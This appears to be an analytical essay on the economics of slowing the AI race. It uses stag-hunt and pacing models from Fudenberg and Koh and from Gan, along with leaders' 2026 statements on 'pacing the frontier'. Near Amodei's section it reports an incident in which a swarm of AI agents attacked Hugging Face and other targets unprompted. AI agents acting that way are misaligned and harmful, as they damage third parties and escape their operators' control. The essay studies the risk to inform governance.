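So a developer that thinks AGI is far away may be *more* tempted to cut corners, because it expects to collect the extra income for longer before any catastrophe. If careful development earns more, perhaps because customers want reliable products, F − C is negative and long timelines favour restraint. Abraham and colleagues emphasise this second case. But AI companies earn money from new models as they release them, so for them it seems at least as likely that cutting corners earns more.

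### What a small cut costs

The objection depends on the first small cut to safety adding almost no risk. This is true in Polborn's model, which assumes that risk rises smoothly from zero once a developer passes the last completely safe level, so someone always makes that cut. Suppose instead that risk rises steeply as soon as a developer passes that level. With two developers, π = 0.1 and α = 3, neither would leave the safe level if making its system 1% stronger added more than about 0.07 percentage points of risk. With α = 30, the figure is about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk from real AI systems rises this abruptly, and developers can find the level where it starts, complete safety can be an equilibrium even though safety is a matter of degree.

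In practice, nobody knows how much risk a small cut in safety adds. Polborn calls Compton's belief that he could calculate a risk of slightly under three in a million "pure fantasy". AI developers probably can't tell a 3% risk from a 4% one either. Some might respond to this uncertainty by keeping a wide safety margin. But a company under pressure to release a product may find it easier to assume that one less week of testing makes no difference.

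The other main assumption is that a small advantage greatly raises the chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues' model allows any level of safety from 0 to 1, but they compare only a full pause with a race that carries a 15% risk. Their formulas also give the payoffs for smaller cuts. One example is a winner-takes-all race between equal rivals, with σ = 0.1 and a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good. If the other state pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing at a 15% risk is worth 0.33, so a full race isn't tempting. Racing at a 3% risk is worth 0.506, a tiny gain but enough to break the pause. Small cuts stop being worthwhile only when catastrophe is more than four times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times for the full race.

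In this model, treating safety as a matter of degree raises the temptation threshold, but a state that fears catastrophe enough will still refuse even the smallest cut, because a slight gain in speed only slightly raises its chance of winning. In Polborn's example, by contrast, going from a 1% to a 2% risk doubles the strength of a system. Nobody has measured whether a small cut in safety brings a small or a large gain in the AI industry. Small leads would be less valuable if companies can copy one another's advances within months and customers switch easily, and more valuable if developers believe the first superintelligence will settle everything.

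Polborn's players also choose once and at the same time, so none of them can respond to a rival's cut in safety. Rivals who see each other's pace may be able to sustain a slower one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies this possibility with two firms that can choose any speed between a pause and a full race. A visible commitment by just one developer can also help. If one developer in Polborn's example bound itself to a 1% risk before the other chose, the rival's best reply would be a risk of about 2.2%, far below the floor of 6.7%. The committed developer would probably lose the contest, but its expected payoff would improve from −2 to about −1.4. UChicago Harris describes a similar result in work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a credible commitment to caution leads competitors to slow down and can leave everyone better off.

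### Can a visible line restore the yes-or-no choice?

A pause or a limit on computing power might rule out small cuts to safety. Suppose the two developers in the example agree to keep the risk at 1%, and can only breach the agreement by a large amount. However decisive the contest is, a developer that cheated while the other complied would do worse than if both had complied, once cheating raised the risk above about 5.5%. This is true even if the cheat were certain to win the whole prize. If the smallest possible breach raises the risk to 10%, R is 3.95, T is about −1, P is −5.5 and S is about −10. The developers are then back in a stag hunt, with a required trust of about 48%.

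A voluntary pause agreement doesn't need to change the payoffs if it rules out small breaches and leaves only large ones, because the small breaches were what made cheating attractive. Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, which would be right if developers could still cheat a little.

A complete halt to large training runs probably comes closest to a yes-or-no choice. A developer who starts a forbidden run does so deliberately and can't easily pass it off as a generous reading of the rules. A limit on computing power leaves more room for small cuts to safety. A developer could exceed it by 2%, or keep to it and spend less time on testing. To restore a yes-or-no choice, a rule has to cover most of the ways a developer can gain an advantage, and rivals have to be able to notice small violations.

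Gan uses the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, to illustrate the problem. The companies agreed to safety controls and outside audits, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, when racing labs are required to raise the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for their customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would be about 4% if a common rule covered research as well.

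A pause also has to end, unless it is a permanent ban. Developers then decide again how careful to be, and they can again make small cuts to safety. Safety research done during the pause would help, though perhaps less than it seems. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the labs respond by going faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

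## Can rivals who watch each other sustain a slower pace over time?

Unlike the players in Polborn's model, AI companies release new models every few months, so each can see roughly how fast the others are moving and speed up in response. If a developer thinks its rival will match any acceleration, it can't expect to gain a lead by speeding up, and without a lead, even a small cut in safety may not be worth the danger.

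The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia develop this idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, finished in September 2026. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

### A safety line that moves

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard, which may rise as the firm moves further past the threshold. If the firm then pauses, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

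A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and lost profits are the only harm the firms count. Until then, a firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both earn more when they advance equally. Both firms discount future profits at a rate r. *Pacing* here means advancing at speed g with capability exactly at the threshold.

If two firms start level with each other and with the threshold, the values of pacing together and racing together, per unit of current profit, are:

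- Both pace: R = 1/(r − g(α − β))
- Both race: P = 1/(r − (α − β) + h)

In the second formula, h is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same to the racers as the actual hazard, which may keep rising. It is higher for patient firms because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race.

The main theorem applies to strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, not on how they got there. It divides the possibilities into three regions.

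| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Universal racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing is not |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and universal racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, they prefer racing together. The upper cutoff is the extra growth one firm gets by racing while the other's speed stays the same, so it does not depend on β.

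Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a firm gains less by racing when the safe pace is fast. But when danger rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist no matter how close g comes to the firms' top speed.

### The middle region in numbers

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½ and the effective hazard is 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so the example falls in the middle region. Joint pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so both firms prefer joint pacing.

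Now suppose that one firm is on the threshold and slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20 against its rival's 0.10. It can race at once, or slow to the safe pace and let the rival catch up, which takes 0.2 units of time. What the slowdown is worth depends on what the rival does after that:

| Leader's choice | Rival paces after catching up | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.370 | 0.340 |
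| Race at once | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Racing is worth the same to the leader whatever the rival does, much like hunting hare in Skyrms's stag hunt. If the leader slows down and the rival races on, the leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up slightly worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival joins in, slowing down is the better choice. The middle region therefore resembles a stag hunt, because moving toward the better equilibrium benefits a firm only if the other follows. The leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace.

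Above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down even without that hope, because a little time without danger is worth more than the lead. If the hazard is a constant 1.2, for example, racing at once is worth 0.313, while slowing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.322.

The paper's pacing strategy requires the leader to let its rival catch up, which it won't do if its lead is too valuable. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would keep racing forever. A lead of 0.29 makes its profits about 2.4 times its rival's. Companies in very unequal positions may therefore fail to pace even though two equal companies would succeed.

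The firms also can't be too far past the threshold when they start. With the same constant hazard, two level firms would pause for safety to catch up only if the wait were shorter than about 0.12 units of time. During a longer wait they would lose too much growth while still facing the hazard, so they would race instead. If both firms raced from the threshold, they would pass this point after about 0.12 units of time. If AI capabilities are already well ahead of safety, as many people who want a slowdown believe, the model's pacing strategy may come too late.

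### The threat of a future race

The paper also considers strategies that depend on the firms' past behavior. In the simplest, called a *grim trigger*, both firms pace until either one speeds up, and then both race forever. Even a slight speedup sets off a full race, so the small cuts in safety that undid restraint in Polborn's model no longer bring an advantage.

The threat to race is credible because once one firm races, the other's best reply is to race too. The threat works when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing from every point along the safe path. It fails below the lower cutoff because the firm prefers the race it is threatened with.

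This reason for restraint differs from the one in the basic stag hunt, where a developer that is certain its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing. Here, a developer might gain a great deal by racing if its rival kept to the slower pace, but it holds back because the rival would speed up in response. Such restraint isn't trust in Kydd's sense, but it doesn't need a regulator either, since each firm can punish the other on its own by doing what is then in its own interest.

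A known weakness of threats like this is that, soon after a departure, both firms would do better to forgive it and return to pacing. If each expects the other to forgive, the threat deters them less. The main theorem relies on more lenient strategies, in which the firm that falls behind races only until it has caught up, and both can then slow down again if safety isn't too far behind.

Cooperation between the firms may still be unsafe for everyone else. When the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and α is greater than r + h, the firms can earn more by taking turns racing past the threshold, one waiting while the other races, than by pacing. Each firm keeps to its turn because breaking the arrangement would set off a full race. They accept the extra danger because they count only their own profits. If they also counted some of society's losses, the range in which they always race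 would shrink.

### When progress is hidden

A company can punish a rival for racing only after it notices. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a version in which a model stays hidden for a fixed time L. The model earns profits and creates danger only when the company deploys it. A company that secretly races throughout this period builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and keeps that lead in the race that follows.

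The longest delay at which pacing survives is called L*. It is the delay at which racing secretly, and then racing openly with a lead, is worth exactly as much as pacing forever. For a constant hazard, the paper's condition simplifies to

L* = U × ln[(U − P)/(U − R)],

where U = 1/(r − α + gβ + h) is the value of racing against a rival that never finds out. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, U is about 0.417 and L* is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, L* is only about 0.09.

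The same formulas show how delay changes the kind of game the firms play. Suppose each firm either races from the start or paces until it detects a rival racing, then races too. R is still 0.40 and P is still 0.345.

| Delay before detection | Races against a pacer (T) | Paces against a racer (S) | Required trust | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% | Stag hunt |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% | Stag hunt |
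| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% | Stag hunt |
| 1.0 | 0.410 | 0.258 | None is enough | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Never detected | 0.417 | 0.256 | None is enough | Prisoner's dilemma |

So two firms with the same preferences and the same beliefs about danger can be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how soon they would catch each other cheating. Even well below L*, a firm may need to be very confident that its rival will pace, because it loses more by pacing if the rival races and gains less if the rival paces too.

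If the constant hazard is above the upper cutoff, a firm has no temptation to race while its rival paces, however long the delay. At a hazard of 1.2, an undetected race against a pacer is worth 0.370, less than the 0.40 from joint pacing. But with any delay, joint racing is also an equilibrium between firms that start level. If they could never observe each other, each would have to be about 72% sure that the other would pace before doing so itself.

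These delays don't translate directly into months, because the model's unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, the firms discount profits at 30% a year, face a hazard of 9% a year in a race, and can tolerate a delay of about six years. If one unit is a single year, the discount rate is an implausible 300% and the tolerable delay is seven months.

L* also depends on how danger grows far beyond the threshold. In the paper's own example, the hazard keeps rising instead of staying constant. An undetected race is then worth 0.3998, slightly less than pacing, so racing wouldn't be worthwhile even in complete secrecy. Nobody knows whether a constant or a rising hazard is closer to real AI development.

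Firms could shorten the delay by telling each other about internal progress before release, for instance through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside a company. Gan considers a more drastic option, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. In his model, no lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its own research adds, so the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Evaluators who report only how fast a lab is moving leave its lead intact, so that approach relies on rivals to respond. Full publication would remove the lead, but in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also give the findings to foreign competitors.

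### Stopping for good

A firm that slows down can speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the opposite case, where a firm that stops can never restart, perhaps because it has lost the staff and equipment to do so. In its model, once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

If two rival firms can each see immediately when the other stops, neither will race forever once the danger is great enough. At some level of technology, a firm would stop even if it believed that its rival had frozen at the same level. Either firm can then stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. Seeing the rival's move solves the coordination problem that players face in a one-shot stag hunt.

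It doesn't remove the earlier competition. In one example, firms that always split a prize evenly stop at a technology level of about 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. If a firm that gets ahead can take a larger share, the firms stop at about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8.

Delay is also a problem here, because a firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues while the rival keeps working. In an example with a constant hazard of 1, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth about 1.18, and stopping alone beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. If it arrives faster, firms that are sure of each other's rationality always stop eventually, though each still prefers that the other stop first.

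The paper then supposes that the rival may be a "crazy type" that keeps racing whatever happens. The outcome depends on trust, meaning the probability that the rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. When trust is high, they may still fail to stop, but the chance of that falls rapidly as trust grows. In the same example, with an average delay of 2, the intermediate range runs from about 9% to 17%. These thresholds are low because the prize for stopping together is so large.

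Faster news can make things worse in this model. Suppose there is an 8% chance that each firm is rational. With an average news delay of 3, an equilibrium exists in which rational firms stop immediately. With a delay of 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm loses little by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, so neither stops first. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first can be worthwhile again, because a firm gains enough from a quick response to justify the risk.

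In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter delay makes pacing easier to sustain. The results differ because firms in that paper start out pacing and watch for a rival that speeds up, while firms in *Racing to Ruin* start out racing and watch for one that stops. AI companies are already racing, so *Racing to Ruin* may be closer to how a slowdown would begin, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* closer to how it would last.

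Being able to restart also makes restraint less risky to try. In the pacing example, the firm with a slight lead loses only about 1.5% of the value of racing if its rival doesn't hold back too, while the firm that stops for good in the other example loses 37%. The two examples use different numbers, so the size of the gap means little, but it makes sense that a firm that can restart would lose less. However, a permanent stop gives the rival more reason to follow, because it doesn't have to worry that the first firm will soon be back.

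### How far the models fit AI companies

Both papers model two firms, but there are more than two serious AI developers. Fudenberg and Koh note that with immediate observation, their argument extends to any number of firms. The last active firm would stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first. This requires every company to see every other company stop and to draw the same conclusion from it. In these models, only the leading firm's technology creates danger, so a pact that leaves out one capable racer doesn't lower the risk while that racer stays ahead. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, additional firms intensify the race, which is another reason not to assume that what works for two firms would work for six.

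The firms in the game also know exactly where the safety threshold is. In reality, one company may sincerely think that its new model is within the safe range while its rival thinks it has broken the agreement. A grim trigger would then start a permanent race because of a difference in measurement. Companies could respond only to large and obvious violations, but that would again leave some room for small cuts in safety.

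*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety progress comes from outside the firms and takes none of their resources. In Gan's model, part of it comes from the labs' own research, which uses computing power they could put to other uses. A firm that paced its capabilities might therefore leave the safety work to its rival. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, joint pacing is no better for the firms than joint racing if safety advances at only a tenth of their top speed. Pausing could even slow safety progress if researchers need more capable systems to learn from.

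Gan's model also has no threshold below which development is perfectly safe. In its baseline, if labs give safety research the same share of computing power as they do when racing, a year of it cuts the danger at every later capability level by about 64%, but some danger always remains. A slower pace may still be worthwhile, but it can't offer the completely safe future that makes joint pacing so attractive in the two-firm example.

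The assumption that firms share beliefs about risk may be the hardest to defend. If one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the second is below the lower cutoff and prefers a joint race to joint pacing. Neither the threat of a race nor evidence that the first firm is pacing will persuade it to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* captures part of this problem with its "crazy type", although a rival that never stops may simply think the danger is small.

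Finally, neither race has a finish line. The threat of future racing can deter a firm only if that race would matter to it, and a developer that expected its next system to give it permanent control of events would have little to fear from its rival's response. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, adds a motive other than profit. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he writes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk each believe the others can't be trusted with extremely powerful AI. A leader who believed this might keep racing near the end for everyone else's sake, even if the company would earn more by slowing down.

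## Do leaders' risk estimates and calls for a slowdown show a preference for joint restraint?

The models can't show what real developers want, but company leaders have discussed it publicly for years, and in September 2026 several of them agreed that AI development should slow down. For this to be a stag hunt, they must prefer joint restraint even to racing alone (R > T). Most of their statements show only that they prefer joint restraint to a joint race (R > P), and only a few go further.

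### The odds that leaders give

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which Time printed in full. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability of extinction.

Amodei has since given a number, telling an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go really badly. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, spoke of a 20% chance of annihilation on Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that month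 that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him adding that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Other leaders prefer not to give a figure. Hassabis said on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025 that a number would suggest a precision nobody has, but that the risk was certainly not zero and probably not negligible. Altman described the worst case in January 2023 as "lights out for all of us", and in the summer of 2026 he spoke about the pace of development rather than the odds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

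Meta has been the most sceptical about AI risk among the large American developers. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, called fears of an AI takeover preposterous, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says companies already have good reasons to make their models safe. The leaders of the main Chinese developers have said much less about it. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but he was talking mainly about jobs. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a stag hunt requires *every* player to prefer joint restraint to racing alone.

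Taken at face value, the figures from Amodei, Musk and Hubinger are high enough for a stag hunt. All three are above the LessWrong post's temptation threshold of 10%, although Hubinger's may be only just above it. They are far above the 1% threshold that applies if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a safe win is good. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the companies badly understate the danger, described expert opinion as split between people who say 2% to 20% and people who say 90% or more. An estimate of 2% would be above the 1% threshold but well below the 10% one.

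### Why an estimate doesn't settle it

These people were forecasting outcomes in the actual world, where several companies are racing and a competitor might win. The model uses the risk from a developer's own system when nobody else is racing, which none of them was estimating.

A leader's overall risk estimate doesn't show whether she is a stag hunter or is tempted to race alone. If she says 25%, she may think the risk is 25% whoever builds the system, or she may think it is 5% if her company wins and 45% if a rival does, with an even chance of each. With the model's usual numbers (W = 1 and D = 9), racing alone is worth −1.5 to her in the first case, so she is a stag hunter, and +0.5 in the second, so she is tempted.

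Amodei seems closer to the version of this leader who is tempted to race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small. If "very small" means 0.5%, a company that made those choices would still be tempted to race alone unless it considered a catastrophe at least 199 times as bad as winning is good. Amodei may well consider it that bad, since a catastrophe could kill everyone. But we can't infer this from a risk estimate, which gives p but not D or W.

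The leaders are also not all forecasting the same event. "Things going really badly" could include a dictatorship that uses AI to dominate everyone else. In the model, that would be a terrible way of losing to a rival (L), not a loss of control (D), and L doesn't affect temptation when the rival has stopped building. The danger Amodei described most concretely in September 2026 was a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company could survive that disaster and might still find it worth risking.

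### The employees' statement

Amodei's September essay is easily confused with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the similarly named statement that inspired its title. Employees of AI companies published the statement on July 28, more than six weeks before the essay. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

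The number of signatories grew after publication. A plain-text copy by akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. The statement's own page showed 1,171 soon afterwards, and Willison counted 1,324 some days later. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough tally from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. In that tally, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, and he found xAI conspicuously absent.

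OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. As The Decoder points out, the signatories jointly requested only the ability to slow AI development if that became necessary, not a slowdown itself, and they did not all agree. Leo Gao, a technical employee of OpenAI, went further in his own comment, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. Another OpenAI employee signed but said he did not favour stopping.

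The signatories said a joint effort was needed because every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions (R > P and P > S) also hold in a stag hunt. The description leaves out whether a developer would do better by racing while the others slow down than by slowing down with them, which is true in a prisoner's dilemma (T > R) but not in a stag hunt.

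One signatory gave a reason that fits a stag hunt better. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, it can remove a developer's fear that a rival willing to hold back will race anyway because it doubts the developer's intentions. If every developer would prefer to race even when the others held back, common knowledge of their worries would achieve nothing until someone changed the payoffs. Schulman also hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which makes more sense if he thought some of them would keep to an arrangement without being forced.

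### Amodei's three steps

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

He said he had changed his mind over the previous few months for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

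Amodei had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. In the language of the game, the value of joint restraint (R) had risen because developers could now do something useful with the time. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
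2. **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination:** the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be checked.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Only the other two steps, which depend on other people, include measures that would directly slow development. Amodei also said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

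He described several possible agreements with China, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI. The hardest to reach would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make development much safer. This is the closest he comes to comparing R with T. If a country gives up so little by slowing down, it presumably also gains little by going fast while its rival is slow.

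But that is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that an authoritarian lead in AI would be a grave danger. If small leads matter a great deal, modest differences in speed do too, and the small cuts in safety that Polborn describes become tempting again. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei's essay warns that AI could escape human control, yet treats a lead in AI as something its holder could use. Bauschard also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. If losing is less terrible than Amodei thinks, developers need less trust in one another before they hold back.

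### What the others said

Altman replied the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He later said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that this was worth it. He also said that OpenAI would not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right".

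Huamani (2026) collects the other reactions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct. In July he had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every company has the responsibility and the incentive to go at whatever pace it needs to train its models safely, and can do so by itself. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, also thought that market forces were enough. If they are right, this is a harmony game, in which each company does best by being careful whatever its rivals do, so there is nothing to coordinate. A developer that believes this won't race recklessly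 by its own standards, but its rivals may doubt those standards, and it has told them not to expect it to join any agreement.

The table separates what each leader offered without conditions from what he tied to the behaviour of others.

| Leader | Offered whatever rivals do | Tied to what others do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators; from November, a 14-day wait before a new leading model helps improve its successors, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model | Industry-wide and international limits on pace; a full pause only within a verifiable global freeze |
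| Altman | Safety work without waiting for a law; embedded evaluators, once Anthropic had promised them | International rules on when to slow or stop |
| Hassabis | Nothing new in his reply | Shared testing standards; a pause if everyone joined |
| Musk | Nothing new in his reply | Competitors testing one another's models |
| Zuckerberg | Each company sets its own safe pace | Nothing, since he rejects a joint slowdown |

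Before any of this, at Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought so. A stag hunter would say something similar, but Hassabis may only have been comparing a pause for everyone with a race. To learn whether R > T, the interviewer would have had to ask what Google DeepMind would do if all the others had already stopped and nobody could force it to stop too.

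On a panel with Hassabis at the same meeting, Amodei suggested that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis. He was confident that the two of them could work something out. He evidently trusts some rivals much more than others, and the least trusted one can keep everybody racing.

An older promise, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, has a different kind of condition. The company said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would then be holding back because a rival was ahead, rather than because the rival was holding back too. This makes sense for a developer that doesn't much mind losing to a project that shares its values, and so has little to fear from holding back alone.

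### A pause nobody wants yet

Amodei's position doesn't fit the simplest form of the stag hunt argument, in which all developers would like to stop. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

These reasons affect different payoffs. The fear that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first is a reason not to stop *alone*, so it lowers S. That fear wouldn't apply if every state stopped. But a joint pause would also lose the benefits of AI, which lowers R. And if Anthropic can build AI safely, it has less to fear from racing alone, which raises T. The last two of his reasons would still apply if China and every rival company had stopped, and both make Anthropic more likely to be tempted to keep building.

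A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would back a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. This may be compatible with his earlier position, if he thinks such a freeze would be acceptable but won't happen. If he means it, his statement is better evidence that R > P than anything in the essays, and it suggests that his objection to a pause is mainly about S. It doesn't show what he would do if the freeze were voluntary.

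Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. He doesn't make this conditional on what rivals do. In the LessWrong model, a developer never has reason to stop alone unless catastrophe is certain. A developer that would stop anyway must either think that its withdrawal lowers the danger or refuse to be the one that causes the disaster. Anthropic would then be a stag hunter at most over some middle range of risk. At lower risk it would race even if the others held back, and at higher risk it would stop whatever they did.

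A developer with Amodei's views could still be in a stag hunt over *pacing* if it would rather everyone go slowly than go fast alone. This is harder to establish than a stag hunt over a pause, because the fear of losing adds to the temptation to speed up, and companies can always go slightly faster than they agreed to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain a slower pace partly because they know of a speed that carries no danger.

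Amodei's critics doubt that he has found such a speed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere near. He had likened Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver needed to stop. After reading in the second essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve its successors, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

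In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if China turns out to be determined to race. A stag hunter who thought someone had to move first might behave this way. Amodei wants the American companies to slow down together while keeping their lead.

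### Other reasons to call for a slowdown

Much of the public argument has been about whether the leaders mean what they say, but their sincerity wouldn't show that restraint is a stag hunt, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also sincerely want a binding slowdown. Proof that Amodei and Altman are frightened would establish that they prefer joint restraint to a joint race (R > P), but they could still prefer racing while others hold back (T > R). If they were insincere, even R > P would be in doubt.

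If the fear is real, leaders should sound at least as worried in private as in public, and people with little to gain should share their fear. Coxon's testimony is the best evidence for this. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt". In his experience, executives and senior researchers play down their fears to the press. Coxon had left his job and was attacking the companies, so he had no obvious reason to defend their honesty. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, long before a slowdown could have protected their current positions.

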